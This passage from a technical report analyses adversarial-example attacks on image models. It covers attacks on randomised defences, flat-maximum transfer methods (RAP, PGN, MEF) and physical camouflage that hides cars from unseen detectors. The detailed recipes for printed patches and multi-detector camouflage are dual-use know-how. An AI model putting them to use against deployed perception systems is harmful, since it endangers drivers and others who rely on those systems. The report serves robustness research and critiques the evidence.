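Results that change with the random seed are another sign, and reported error bars can miss this variation. Sitawarin and colleagues built each set of examples once and tested it under ten random draws of the defence, so their 95% intervals of about half a point either way leave out the variation from building the examples. They report results for 200 steps with ten samples twice, apparently from separate runs, and the two figures differ by up to 1.2 points for the attacks in the table and by 2.2 for another variant. These gaps are small compared with a fall to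 6.3%, but they matter when one attack beats another by a point.

The most useful sign that an attack is still too weak is that accuracy keeps falling as the tester adds samples, as it did for DRIFT. Stable accuracy, however, does not show that the attack is strong enough. On Imagenette, accuracy under ordinary EOT stayed at about 75% with 5, 10 or 20 samples, but another attack within the same budget reduced it to 6.3%.

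Stopping at the first success also weakens an attack on a randomised model, since that success may come from one lucky random draw. AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks, usually stops working on an image once the model misclassifies it. Combined with EOT, it left the Imagenette defence with 85.5% accuracy, well above the figure under ordinary EOT. AutoAttack's mode for randomised models, which uses 20 samples, left accuracy at 88.6%, less than half a percentage point below the accuracy without an attack.

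### How many steps to take

More steps nearly always raise the success rate on the surrogate, but may not raise it on other models. Dong and colleagues varied the number of steps from 1 to 10 on an Inception-v3 surrogate. The iterated attack's success rate rose from 72.3% to 100% on the surrogate but fell from 28.2% to 22.8% on Inception-v4. The momentum attack reached 100% on the surrogate without losing its transferability. Part of the iterated attack's decline may again come from a smaller perturbation. *SoK* found that most transfer attacks do improve with more iterations, so a tester should plot the success rate on a few held-out models against the number of steps, rather than stop once the attack succeeds on the surrogate.

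Targeted attacks usually run for many more steps than untargeted ones. Dong and colleagues won the 2017 competition with momentum, using 10 steps for untargeted examples and 20 or 40 for targeted ones. The benchmark's targeted attacks run for 300 steps.

A plausible reason is that a targeted attack has to build and revise the features of one particular object. With ten steps of 1.6 levels and a limit of 16, a pixel value that moves the wrong way once can no longer reach the limit, and one that does so five times ends where it started. With 300 steps and projection, the attack can correct early mistakes, because a value can cross from one limit to the other in 20 steps.

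Running an attack for many steps is not enough to make it transfer. SU, a targeted attack in the benchmark that optimises the whole image together with random crops of it, has a 100% success rate on the surrogate but averages 5.4% on the seven unseen ordinary models. L2T, which uses varied transformations, averages 77.6% on the same models in the same number of steps.

Attacks on randomised defences can require even more computation. After 50 steps, the first three attacks in the Imagenette table are within about 2 points of one another, and a tester who stopped there would conclude that the loss makes little difference and that the defence keeps at least about 80% of its accuracy. After 800 steps, they are 20 points apart. Even the complete attack needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy began to level off, which at ten samples per step is over 10,000 gradients per image. Such attacks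 also take too much computation to use in adversarial training. When Sitawarin and colleagues trained the Imagenette defence on examples from a 50-step version, its accuracy under attack rose only from 6.3% to 8.7%.

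## Whether flat regions of the loss make examples transfer

Several attacks look for a flat maximum, where the surrogate's loss is high and stays high when the input moves a little. Such an example is meant to still work on a victim whose loss differs somewhat from the surrogate's. Most of these attacks transfer better than momentum alone, but they also compute many more gradients, so it is uncertain how much of the gain comes from flatness.

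### A sharp peak and a flat one

A loss landscape over inputs is the surrogate's loss on every possible image, with the weights fixed. The attacker changes the image to raise this loss as much as the perturbation budget allows.

Suppose the input is a single number and the surrogate's loss has two peaks that the attacker can reach. At a distance $|x|$ from the centre of each peak, the loss is $10-10|x|$ for the sharp peak and $7-2|x|$ for the flat one. A plain attack ends at the sharp peak because it is higher. Now suppose the victim's loss has the same two peaks, each displaced by $d$. An example at the centre of a surrogate peak is then a distance $d$ from the centre of the matching peak in the victim's loss.

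| Displacement $d$ | Victim's loss, sharp peak | Victim's loss, flat peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.375 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 5.4 |

The flat peak is better once the displacement exceeds 0.375. If the victim model is wrong whenever its loss is above 4, the sharp peak works up to a displacement of 0.6 and the flat one up to 1.5.

This example assumes that the victim has the same peaks in slightly different places. A real victim may have no peak there, in which case flatness on the surrogate does not help the attack transfer.

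The hypothesis that flat regions help examples transfer comes from research on training, where networks whose weights lie in a flat minimum often do better on new data. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023) apply this idea to adversarial examples in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, treating the perturbation like the weights and unseen models like new data. They acknowledge that there is still no theory linking flatness to transfer.

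### How RAP, PGN and MEF search

Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) looks for an example whose worst neighbour still has a high loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \min_{\|n\|_\infty\le\rho}\ L(f(x+\delta+n),y).$$

At each step, the attacker first takes several inner sign steps down the loss to find a harmful offset $n$, then updates $\delta$ using the gradient at $x+\delta+n$. The attacker uses the offset only to compute this gradient. Searching for the offset too early slows the increase in loss, so RAP begins with ordinary steps. Ge and colleagues ran RAP for 400 steps, starting the search after step 100 and taking ten inner steps each time.

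Penalising the gradient norm (PGN), the attack that Ge and colleagues propose, subtracts a penalty for steepness:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ L(f(x+\delta),y)-\lambda\max_{x'}\|\nabla L(f(x'),y)\|_2,$$

where $x'$ ranges over a neighbourhood of $x+\delta$. Finding the steepest point takes too much computation, so PGN uses random neighbours and evaluates the loss there too.

The penalty's own gradient involves second derivatives. Let $g$ be the gradient at $x'$, $u=g/\|g\|_2$ its direction, and $H$ the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the input moves. The gradient of $\|g\|_2$ is $Hu$. A small step of length $\alpha$ downhill changes the gradient by about $-\alpha Hu$, so two ordinary gradients are enough:

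$$g-\lambda Hu\ \approx\ (1-b)\,\nabla L(x')+b\,\nabla L(x'-\alpha u),\qquad b=\lambda/\alpha.$$

Ge and colleagues set $b$ to 0.5 and average over 20 random neighbours, which takes 40 gradients per step. With $b=1$, PGN would use only the downhill gradient and would resemble RAP with a single inner step from a random start.

Maximin expected flatness (MEF) combines random sampling with a search for bad neighbours. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling* (Qiu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version called NCS.

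1. Draw 20 random points around the current example.
2. Move each one slightly in a direction that should lower the objective. The direction comes from gradients saved in the two previous steps, so this needs no new gradient.
3. Compute the gradient at each moved point and average them.
4. Add the average to the momentum total and take a sign step.

The objective is the average loss over the points minus a small multiple of the standard deviation of those losses. Qiu and colleagues show that RAP and PGN are special cases under certain conditions. The connection with PGN holds in a small neighbourhood, where the loss is almost linear. If each pixel value moves independently by up to $\xi$, the standard deviation of the loss is about $\xi\|\nabla L\|_2/\sqrt3$, so penalising the standard deviation also penalises the gradient norm.

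The two peaks show how the searches differ. Here $\xi$ is the sampling radius, and $\gamma$ is how far MEF moves each point.

| What the attack maximises | Sharp peak | Flat peak | Flat peak preferred when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at the centre | $10$ | $7$ | never |
| Lowest loss within $\rho$ (RAP) | $10-10\rho$ | $7-2\rho$ | $\rho>0.375$ |
| Loss minus $\lambda$ times the slope (PGN's penalty) | $10-10\lambda$ | $7-2\lambda$ | $\lambda>0.375$ |
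| Average loss within $\xi$ | $10-5\xi$ | $7-\xi$ | $\xi>0.75$ |
| Average loss after moving each point down by $\gamma$ (MEF) | $10-5\xi-10\gamma$ | $7-\xi-2\gamma$ | $\xi/2+\gamma>0.375$ |

Even without an explicit penalty, plain averaging over neighbours also favours the flat peak if the neighbourhood is wide enough. The neighbourhoods used in practice are very wide. With a budget of 16 brightness levels, PGN draws neighbours up to 48 levels away and MEF up to 32, whereas MEF's deliberate move is only 2.4 levels. MEF also gives the standard deviation a tiny weight, about 0.0006 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. MEF therefore mostly increases the average loss over very noisy copies of the image, much like an attack that uses random noise for input diversity.

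### How much the extra gradients could explain

The table shows average success rates, in per cent, from Wang and colleagues' benchmark. The gradient counts come from Qiu and colleagues' experiments, which may have used different settings.

| Attack | Overall average | Unseen ordinary models | Defences | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum alone (MI-FGSM) | 38.3 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 10 |
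| GNP | 43.6 | 42.7 | 33.6 | not counted |
| Variance tuning (VMI-FGSM) | 52.7 | 54.6 | 40.8 | 200 |
| RAP | 53.6 | 58.4 | 37.6 | 3,100 |
| GRA | 67.9 | 71.7 | 56.6 | not counted |
| PGN | 70.6 | 75.7 | 57.8 | 400 |
| MEF | 77.5 | 86.7 | 60.3 | 200 |

The number of gradients alone doesn't explain these results, so how an attack uses them evidently matters. RAP uses by far the most gradients but does worst of the three flatness attacks, while MEF uses about as many as variance tuning and beats it by 25 points.

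Comparing GNP and GRA helps separate the effect of the penalty from that of the sampling. GNP penalises the gradient norm much as PGN does, but without averaging over random neighbours, and scores 5.3 points higher than momentum. GRA averages gradients from random neighbours and damps the update where the gradient's sign keeps changing. It has no explicit flatness penalty, yet comes within 2.7 points of PGN. Most of PGN's 32-point lead over momentum could therefore come from sampling a wide neighbourhood.

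Ge and colleagues also tested the penalty with few gradients, adding it to I-FGSM with Inc-v3 as the surrogate and measuring success on four unseen models. The average success rate rose from 30.1% to 39.2% with the two-gradient approximation and to 40.5% with exact second derivatives. Running time for 1,000 images rose from 52 seconds to 96 with the approximation and to 470 with the exact version, which also needed almost five times the memory.

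The nine-point gain is substantial for one extra gradient per step, but the penalty may not account for all of it. The simplified objective also evaluates the loss term at a random neighbour of the example, which is a form of input diversity. In another test, where the objective kept the loss term at the example itself, the penalty added an average of 5.3 points to I-FGSM and 7.2 to MI-FGSM.

When Ge and colleagues varied $b$ while keeping 20 samples, transfer improved as $b$ rose from 0 to 0.5. At $b=0$ only neighbourhood averaging remains, so the downhill gradient seems to help. But it also doubles the number of gradients, so a fairer comparison would give the version without it 40 random neighbours.

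Perturbation size may also explain the better transfer. Steadier gradients move more pixel values to the $L_\infty$ limit, which increases the perturbation's $L_2$ size, and Chen and colleagues found that perturbations with a larger $L_2$ size generally transfer better at the same $L_\infty$ limit. A test of whether flatness improves transfer would have to hold $L_2$ size fixed as well.

### Flatness and transfer across nine attacks

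Qiu and colleagues measured flatness directly. They built adversarial examples from 100 random images with nine gradient-based attacks, once with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and once with Inception-v3. They then sampled 100 points around each example and computed two measures of how much the surrogate's loss varied there: the slope, which is the average change in loss from the centre divided by distance, and the standard deviation of the sampled losses.

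They report rank correlations between standard deviation and transfer of −0.92 on ResNet-50 and −1 on Inception-v3, but the figures in their table give about −0.88 and −0.95. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that the flatter of any two attacks always transfers better, but on Inception-v3 a variant of the momentum attack that they label PI had a lower standard deviation than variance tuning and transferred less well. The correlations they report for the slope, −0.90 and −0.87, do match the table.

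These correlations are strong, but each is based on only nine attacks, and both sets use the same attacks and many of the same victim models. The ResNet-50 figures for five of the attacks show why the correlations are weak evidence about what causes transfer. EMI-FGSM averages gradients along the direction of the previous step and does not explicitly search for flat regions.

| Attack | Slope | Standard deviation | Transfer (%) |
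|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 0.440 | 0.408 | 58.3 |
| EMI-FGSM | 0.369 | 0.395 | 79.1 |
| RAP | 0.065 | 0.394 | 79.6 |
| PGN | 0.100 | 0.394 | 89.4 |
| MEF (as NCS) | 0.063 | 0.394 | 94.0 |

RAP's slope is less than a fifth of EMI-FGSM's, yet they transfer equally well. PGN reaches a steeper region than RAP but transfers ten points better. RAP and MEF have almost the same slope but differ by 14 points in transfer. The pattern on Inception-v3 is similar, so flatness alone doesn't determine how well an attack transfers.

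The standard deviation falls by less than 4% from the worst attack to the best, while transfer rises by 36 points. Rank correlation doesn't show how small this fall is because it uses only the order of the values.

The two measures are also hard to reconcile. If the sampled points were within a distance of 0.5, as the stated radius suggests, then at RAP's slope the loss would change by at most about 0.03 on average, far too little to produce a standard deviation of 0.39. The points may have been much farther from the example.

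Attacks that reach flatter regions also tend to be newer and to average more gradients, so any of these differences could produce the correlation between flatness and transfer. To isolate the effect of flatness, an experiment would need to match the attacks on loss, perturbation size and number of gradients.

### A bound on the victim's loss

*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, from the group that introduced RAP, provides some of the missing theory. It treats the surrogates as random draws from one distribution of models and the victims as random draws from another. It then derives a PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound, which holds with a chosen probability over the draw of surrogates.

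Let $R_V(\hat x)$ be the average failure of the example $\hat x$ on the victims, measured by a loss that is low when the attack succeeds, and let $\hat R_S(\hat x)$ be its average failure on the $K$ surrogates in use. The maxima in this report therefore become minima here. The bound is

$$R_V(\hat x)\ \le\ \hat R_S(\hat x)+\Big[\max_{\|n\|_2\le\rho}\hat R_S(\hat x+n)-\hat R_S(\hat x)\Big]+\frac{D}{c_1}+c_2r+C.$$

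| Term | Meaning | Can the attacker control it? |
|---|---|---|
| $\hat R_S(\hat x)$ | Surrogate loss: how badly the example fails on the surrogates | Yes, by optimising the example |
| Bracket | Sharpness: how much worse the failure becomes at the worst nearby point | Yes, by seeking a flat region |
| $D/c_1$ | Model discrepancy between surrogates and victims | Only by guessing which surrogates resemble the victims |
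| $c_2r$ | An allowance that depends on how well candidate examples must work on the surrogates | Partly |
| $C$ | Confidence: the uncertainty from using only $K$ surrogates | By using more surrogates |

The discrepancy $D$ compares the models only on examples that already work on the surrogates. In the simplest version, it is the largest gap between the average failure on victims and on surrogates for any such example. The bound is then little more than the statement that failure on the victims can't exceed failure on the surrogates plus this gap. The attacker can't compute the gap without access to the victims.

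The confidence term is

$$C=\sqrt{\frac{\frac d2\log\!\Big(1+\frac{\epsilon^2}{\rho^2}\big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{\log K}{d}}\big)^2\Big)+\log\frac Kq+\tilde O(1)}{2(K-1)}},$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values, $q$ is the probability that the bound fails, and $\tilde O(1)$ stands for smaller terms. With one surrogate the denominator is zero, so the bound does not cover the usual transfer attack.

The term can also be large even with many surrogates. For a 299 × 299 colour image, $K=200$ and $\rho=\epsilon$, it is about 15, so the bound guarantees nothing if the loss lies between 0 and 1, as the simplest version assumes. A larger $\rho$ reduces $C$, but the attacker must keep the loss favourable over a wider neighbourhood.

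The theorem justifies treating flatness as one useful factor, but it does not show that a flatter example will transfer better. It gives only an upper limit on the victim models' loss, and lowering that limit need not lower the actual loss. *Seeking Flat Minima* itself states that low sharpness alone cannot guarantee high transfer.

### Flat regions that don't help

A region can be perfectly flat but useless to an attacker because its loss is low. When the surrogate classifies a clean image correctly with near certainty, the loss is close to zero and the gradient is usually tiny. Suppose the one-dimensional landscape also has a plateau with a loss of 1 and no slope. Under PGN's penalty, the flat peak scores higher than the sharp one once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.375, but the plateau scores higher than both once $\lambda$ exceeds 3. An attacker therefore has to check that the loss is high as well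 as flat.

*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes regions that look flat from nearby but have steep drops around them. It argues that RAP can settle in a poor region if its search radius or steps are too small, and that PGN can treat a small level patch as a flat maximum. The paper's attack combines the drop in loss with the size of the gradient to measure flatness.

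For instance, a peak could have a loss of 8 up to a distance of 0.1 from its centre and then fall with a slope of 40. A search within 0.1 of the centre would find no slope, but a victim displaced by 0.3 would have a loss of 0, compared with 6.4 on the ordinary flat peak.

The problem comes more from the search than from the definition of flatness. The loss can't change between two points by more than the distance between them times the steepest gradient along the way. An attack that found the steepest gradient in a large enough neighbourhood would therefore detect the drop in loss. PGN samples only a few random points among an enormous number of directions, so it can miss that gradient.

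*Transferability Bound Theory* (2024) derives its own bound and makes the broader objection that a flatter example does not necessarily transfer better. Its attack, TPA, still penalises the average gradient norm around the example, so the paper does not rule out that flatness can help.

*Seeking Flat Minima* also reports another setting in which flatness attacks lose their advantage. All attacks used five surrogate architectures, including two adversarially trained ones, with a budget of only 4/255. DRAP, the attack the paper proposes, applies RAP separately to each of 200 surrogates. The table gives average success rates on ordinary victim models, in per cent.

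| Attack | Convolutional networks | Transformers and related models |
|---|---|---|
| RAP | 45.2 | 19.5 |
| TPA | 51.2 | 20.1 |
| MEF | 54.6 | 24.3 |
| Momentum alone | 55.1 | 23.2 |
| PGN | 66.1 | 27.1 |
| DRAP | 80.3 | 42.6 |
| SIA (separate transformations of image blocks) | 82.9 | 49.2 |

RAP does worse than momentum alone, and MEF does about the same. The comparison is not entirely fair to them. Momentum ran for ten steps because longer runs weaken it, but MEF ran for 200, although Qiu and colleagues used ten. Variance tuning also ran for 200 steps and fell to 45.0% on the convolutional networks, ten points below momentum, although it clearly beats momentum in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. The long runs may have harmed several attacks.

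DRAP's large gain over RAP can't come from the search for flatness alone, since both attacks use it. DRAP also adds many varied surrogates, a separate offset for each one, and momentum. SIA still outperforms DRAP without an explicit flatness objective, except on adversarially trained victims. On two adversarially trained wide ResNets, DRAP succeeds in 26.8% and 34.3% of cases, compared with 17.7% and 23.1% for SIA.

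### Choosing a smoother surrogate

An attacker can change the surrogate so that its loss landscape is smoother or less specific to one set of weights, instead of searching one landscape for a flat region.

LGV continues to train a finished network with a high, constant learning rate and saves the weights along the way. The attacker uses the saved networks as surrogates. The high learning rate keeps the weights moving around a broad region of good solutions, where networks have similar accuracy but make somewhat different predictions. A perturbation that works on many of these networks depends less on the exact weights of any one.

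DRAP collects its surrogates in much the same way. It fine-tunes five pretrained models for 40 epochs (passes through the training data) and saves each model after every epoch, which produces the 200 networks. Successive versions of a model share most of what they have learned, so they are a poor fit for the theorem's assumption of independent draws.

Early stopping needs only one network, with weights saved before training has finished. The usual arguments for it are that late training makes the network more sensitive to small changes, or that a network learns general features first and brittle details later. Better transfer from an early version wouldn't by itself show which explanation is right. These arguments also often refer to a loss that is flat over the weights, which doesn't necessarily make it flat over the input.

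The best evidence that a smoother surrogate improves transfer comes from slight adversarial training. In Jiang and Chen's comparison of ResNet-50s, it more than doubled the success rate on Swin-B, a gain of 47 points. PGN adds only 32 points to momentum in the benchmark, although the victim models differ. Adversarial training of the surrogate leaves the attack unchanged and requires no extra gradients during it, so the gain must come from the surrogate. The attacker has to train such a model or find one.

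Adversarial training makes a model produce consistent outputs when its input changes slightly, which tends to smooth its loss. Jiang and Chen's main robust surrogate did have a steadier gradient than the ordinary one. This fits the flatness hypothesis, but *Defense That Attacks* found more general features in such surrogates, and these could explain the transfer without flatness.

Transfer success fell with every further increase in the perturbation budget used in adversarial training, and at 8/255 it was close to the ordinary surrogate's. If smoothness alone determined transfer, success should not fall as the surrogate gets smoother. The surrogate trained at 8/255 had unusually noisy gradients, which may explain its result, but the decline began at much smaller budgets. A strongly robust model may transfer poorly because it relies on features that ordinary victims use less. In terms of the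 bound, sharpness would fall while the discrepancy between surrogate and victims grows.

### What averaging and smoothness penalties do to the landscape

Averaging the loss over random noise leaves the surrogate's own loss unchanged but gives the attacker a smoothed version to maximize, in which narrow peaks lose more height than broad ones. If the noise moves the input by up to 0.5 in either direction, the top of the sharp peak falls from 10 to 7.5 and its corner becomes rounded, while the flat peak falls only from 7 to 6.5.

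EOT does something similar for rotations, shifts and changes of brightness. If the average loss over those transformations is high, the loss usually stays high under them, so the example lies in a region that is flat in those directions but may be steep in others. It is an inference that the region is also flat in the directions that matter for another model, and Qiu and colleagues measured only gradient-based attacks.

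Some indirect evidence comes from Ge and colleagues, who combined PGN with DIM's resizing and padding. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, average success on six unseen models, three of them adversarially trained, was 33.6% for momentum, 47.0% for DIM, 72.8% for PGN and 81.4% for the combination. DIM adds 13 points to momentum and 9 to PGN, so the benefits of DIM and PGN overlap only partly. Resizing may contribute something besides flatness. The gain over PGN may also be smaller because success rates near 100% on some victims leave less room for improvement.

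A total-variation penalty lowers the attacker's objective wherever the perturbation is rough, without changing the surrogate's loss. The resulting perturbation is smoother, but it can still lie on a steep part of the loss. Blurring the gradient, as TIM does, changes only the direction of the steps. Showing that either method finds flat maxima requires separately measuring the loss around the finished example.

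The four-pixel linear model shows that robustness doesn't require flatness. Its gradient is the same at every input, so no perturbation lies in a flatter region than any other. Averaging over the shift still produced a perturbation that worked better on average, and a strong enough roughness penalty produced one that lost none of its effect under the shift. Both perturbations improved because they used a pattern whose effect the shift could not reverse.

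## Combining the techniques for printed objects and deployed systems

An attack on a printed object has to survive the printer, the camera and changes of viewpoint, and usually has to fool a model the attacker cannot inspect. Attackers therefore combine averaging over transformations, several surrogate models and a smoothness penalty in one objective. A recent attack of this kind hid a scale-model car from unseen detectors in about 70% of tests. However, when researchers tried earlier printed attacks on commercial cars, 28 of 30 combinations failed.

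### The combined objective

Let $p$ be the printed patch or texture, $f_1,\dots,f_K$ the surrogates and $x$ a scene. A typical objective is

$$\min_{0\le p\le 1}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,\mathbb E_{x,\tau}\big[L_k\big(f_k(A_\tau(p,x))\big)\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{TV}(p)+\gamma\,\mathrm{NPS}(p).$$

The first term is the EOT average over scenes and transformations $\tau$, summed over the surrogates with weights $w_k$. The loss $L_k$ falls as the attack on surrogate $k$ succeeds. Against an object detector, it is often the highest confidence that the detector gives to any object. The function $A_\tau$ places the transformed print in the scene:

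$$A_\tau(p,x)=m_\tau\odot\tau(p)+(1-m_\tau)\odot x.$$

Here $\odot$ denotes entrywise multiplication, and the mask $m_\tau$ confines the change to the area of the print. The entries of $p$ must stay within the pixel range.

The last term, the non-printability score (NPS), discourages colours that a printer can't reproduce. If $C$ is a list of printable colours, the score adds up each pixel's distance to the nearest one:

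$$\mathrm{NPS}(p)=\sum_{i,j}\min_{c\in C}\|p_{i,j}-c\|.$$

Many attacks use only some of these terms. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019) combined both penalties with a person detector's confidence and set the weights by trial and error. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) summed the losses of several detectors and added a small smoothness penalty. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) used both penalties, while *CDUPatch* (2025) used only the smoothness penalty.

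### Whether printable colours help

The colour penalty leaves the optimiser fewer colours, so it should weaken the digital attack in exchange for a more faithful print. *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) reports printed patches that never raised a detector's confidence in a false stop sign above 0.5, and attributes this to the penalty.

*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) measured which colours a printer could produce, then optimised patches for aerial images with and without that limit, three times each. The printable patch did reliably better on three of six segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image, and probably on two more. The unrestricted patch did better on an open-vocabulary segmentation model and on two of four detectors, although neither patch had much effect on any detector. Tests on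 eleven further patches did not support the natural explanation that printable patches gain from having duller colours and smoother patterns. Why the effect varies between the attacked models is still unknown.

A patch may also tolerate some colour error without any penalty. *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023) added random errors to simulate printing. Errors of up to 20% lowered the success rate from 89.4% to 83.3% for a patch with the full brightness range, but from 74.2% to 27.3% for a patch restricted to 0.24 of the range. A real printer would probably lower the rates further, because random errors partly cancel between neighbouring pixels, whereas a printer tends to shift every pixel of the same colour in the same direction.

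### How the terms pull against one another

A patch that must work under a wider range of transformations needs to be printed larger. Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020), in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, optimised patches for 100 target labels on ResNet-50 and tested them on the same network. Patches optimised over a wider range of rotations had a lower peak success rate but a higher average one. Size mattered more than rotation or position, and success fell steeply once the patch was narrower than about 30% of the image. Patches optimised at large sizes also worked better when shrunk than those optimised at small sizes did when enlarged, perhaps because a large patch depends less on individual pixels.

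Attackers can limit this problem by designing for less variation. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) lists rotations of up to 15 degrees either way as typical, whereas Athalye and colleagues allowed any rotation for their printed objects. But the attacker doesn't control how far away the camera is, and a print large enough to work at a distance is conspicuous. Wei and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between effectiveness, stealth and robustness.

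The smoothness and colour penalties can also conflict, depending on the form of the smoothness penalty. Suppose a printer has only black (0) and white (1). A row of five pixels can rise gradually, as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, or jump, as 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The gradual row has a non-printability score of 1 and the jump has a score of 0. Both have a total variation of 1, so an ordinary total variation penalty does not stop the optimiser from choosing the printable row. A penalty on squared differences would be 0.25 for the gradual row and 1 for the jump, so it would favour greys that the printer cannot produce.

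On a three-dimensional object, the smoothness penalty also conflicts with averaging over views. Each view shows only part of the texture, so the adversarial loss provides a gradient only for that part, while the penalty applies to the whole texture. When the camera faces the front of a car, the penalty smooths out the pattern on the back.

Adding surrogates creates another conflict. If two surrogate detectors need opposite changes to the same part of the texture, their gradients cancel. If one gradient is much larger, the sum mostly follows it and can weaken the attack on the other detector.

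### A camouflage optimised against four detectors

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, address the last two conflicts. They optimise a 512 × 512 pixel texture that covers a car and makes detectors miss it. The images come from the driving simulator CARLA, with 60 locations for optimisation and 20 for testing. The images cover four lighting conditions, distances of 5 to 40 metres, and views from every side at elevations of up to 50 degrees. A differentiable renderer wraps the texture around the car in the right pose and light, so gradients can pass from the detector back to the texture.

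The objective combines a detection loss, a feature loss and the square-root form of total variation, with no printable-colour penalty. The detection loss lowers the detector's confidence in every box that sufficiently overlaps the car, whatever the box's label. The feature loss makes the detector's internal activations weak and even inside the car's outline.

To choose surrogates, they computed the cosine similarity between the gradients of every pair of detectors in a pool. They started with the least similar pair, then repeatedly added the detector whose highest similarity to any already chosen was lowest. This selected two convolutional detectors, YOLOv3 and ConvNeXt, and two transformers, Swin-T and ViTDet. Mixed pairs worked far better as surrogates than Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, which are closely related. Success rose as the number of surrogates went from two to four, but a fifth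 added little.

The victims were the other detectors in the same pool. The selection therefore used the victims' gradients, which an attacker facing an unknown model would not have. The pool also included Swin-S, a close relative of Swin-T, so the results on unseen models may overstate transfer to a less familiar system.

### Aligning the gradients

Liu and colleagues combine the surrogates' gradients with a method they call orthogonal gradient alignment (OGA). They divide the texture into blocks of 16 × 16 pixels and apply the method to each block, because the detectors' gradients may conflict on a car's door but agree on its roof.

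1. Compute the gradient for each surrogate and make these the columns of a matrix $G$.
2. Compute $M=G^\top G$, which contains the gradients' lengths and angles, and decompose it as $V\Sigma V^\top$, with eigenvectors in $V$ and eigenvalues in $\Sigma$.
3. Replace $G$ by $GB$, where $B=\sqrt{\bar\lambda}\,V\Sigma^{-1/2}V^\top$ and $\bar\lambda$ is the average eigenvalue.
4. Add the new gradients, with more weight on surrogates that still detect the car.

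Multiplying out gives $(GB)^\top(GB)=\bar\lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The new gradients are therefore orthogonal and equally long, so none cancels another or dominates by its size.

In a block with only two values, for example, the change $(4,0)$ might help the attack on one surrogate and $(-1,1)$ the attack on another. Their average, $(1.5,\,0.5)$, helps the first attack but harms the second, since its dot product with $(-1,1)$ is $-1$. OGA turns the two directions into about $(2.94,\,0.59)$ and $(-0.59,\,2.94)$, whose average, about $(1.18,\,1.77)$, helps both attacks. If the original gradients are more unequal and closer to opposite, even the aligned step can harm one of the attacks.

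Liu and colleagues also write that a conflict automatically shortens the combined step. The formula doesn't do this when the scale is an average eigenvalue. For fixed weights, the step's length then depends on the lengths of the original gradients, not on the angles between them. In the example, the step's length grows from 1.58 to 2.12.

Much of OGA's success comes from dividing the texture into small blocks. When OGA treated the texture as a single block, the success rate was 71.0% on unseen convolutional detectors and 73.7% on unseen transformers. With 16 × 16 blocks, the rates were 82.1% and 80.0%, and the time per step rose from 1.27 to 1.89 seconds. Blocks of 8 × 8 did not raise the rates further and took 5.23 seconds per step.

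Conflicts grow when the attack must fool models that perform different tasks. Liu and colleagues optimised one texture against a detector and a segmentation model together, and compared OGA with an equally weighted sum of the gradients. The table gives results on models they did not use to build the texture. Average precision (AP) measures detection accuracy, and IoU measures the overlap between the predicted and true areas of the car. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

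| Texture | DINO (AP) | Cascade R-CNN (AP) | SAN (IoU) | MaskFormer (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 80.7 | 89.8 | 84.4 | 85.1 |
| Two detectors, OGA | 16.6 | 21.8 | 80.4 | 54.7 |
| Detector and segmentation model, plain sum | 37.4 | 41.2 | 77.6 | 36.6 |
| Detector and segmentation model, OGA | 24.2 | 28.8 | 63.2 | 27.1 |

Replacing one detector with a segmentation model weakens the attack on other detectors, but much less under OGA than under the plain sum. OGA also does better on both segmentation models. The plain sum lacks both OGA's alignment and its adaptive weights, so the weights may explain part of this advantage.

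### What each part contributes

Liu and colleagues removed one part of the attack at a time and measured how often the detector's confidence in the car fell below 50%. Two parts are new. One stops all updates to hidden areas of the texture so the smoothness penalty can't erase them. The other blanks out random blocks at each step so the attack doesn't depend on a few spots. All figures are percentages.

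| Version | Surrogates | Unseen convolutional detectors | Unseen transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete attack, simulated | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.0 |
| Without the smoothness penalty | 63.7 | 67.9 | 66.5 |
| Without the feature loss | 57.9 | 68.8 | 64.9 |
| Without the detection loss | 40.7 | 41.7 | 47.0 |
| Without protection of hidden areas | 66.6 | 73.6 | 70.3 |
| Without random blanking | 70.0 | 75.9 | 73.4 |
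| Complete attack, scale model | 65.7 | 72.8 | 70.6 |

The smoothness penalty adds 13 to 14 points in every column. These tests were simulated, so the penalty probably helps because changes of distance and angle destroy fine patterns even without printing. The gain is about as large on the surrogates as on unseen models, so smoothness seems to help the pattern survive a change of view rather than transfer to other models. This fits its poor record in transfer between ordinary classifiers.

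The feature loss is meant to prevent overfitting to the surrogates, and it clearly strengthens the attack. Removing it weakens the attack by 19 points on the surrogates and by 13 to 15 points on unseen models. If the loss worked by reducing overfitting, removing it should hurt most on the unseen models, so these figures don't show that it works that way.

The attack succeeds more often on unseen models than on its surrogates, probably because the two groups contain different detectors and the surrogates are harder to fool on average.

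For the physical test, Liu and colleagues covered a 1:18 scale model of a car with printed film and photographed it from various angles and distances and in different surroundings. The success rate was 9 to 11 points lower than in the simulator. They attribute the drop to differences between the simulated and real scenes, though colour errors in the print could also have contributed. They did not repeat the ablations on the scale model, so the effect of the smoothness penalty there is unknown.

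### Road signs in realistic images

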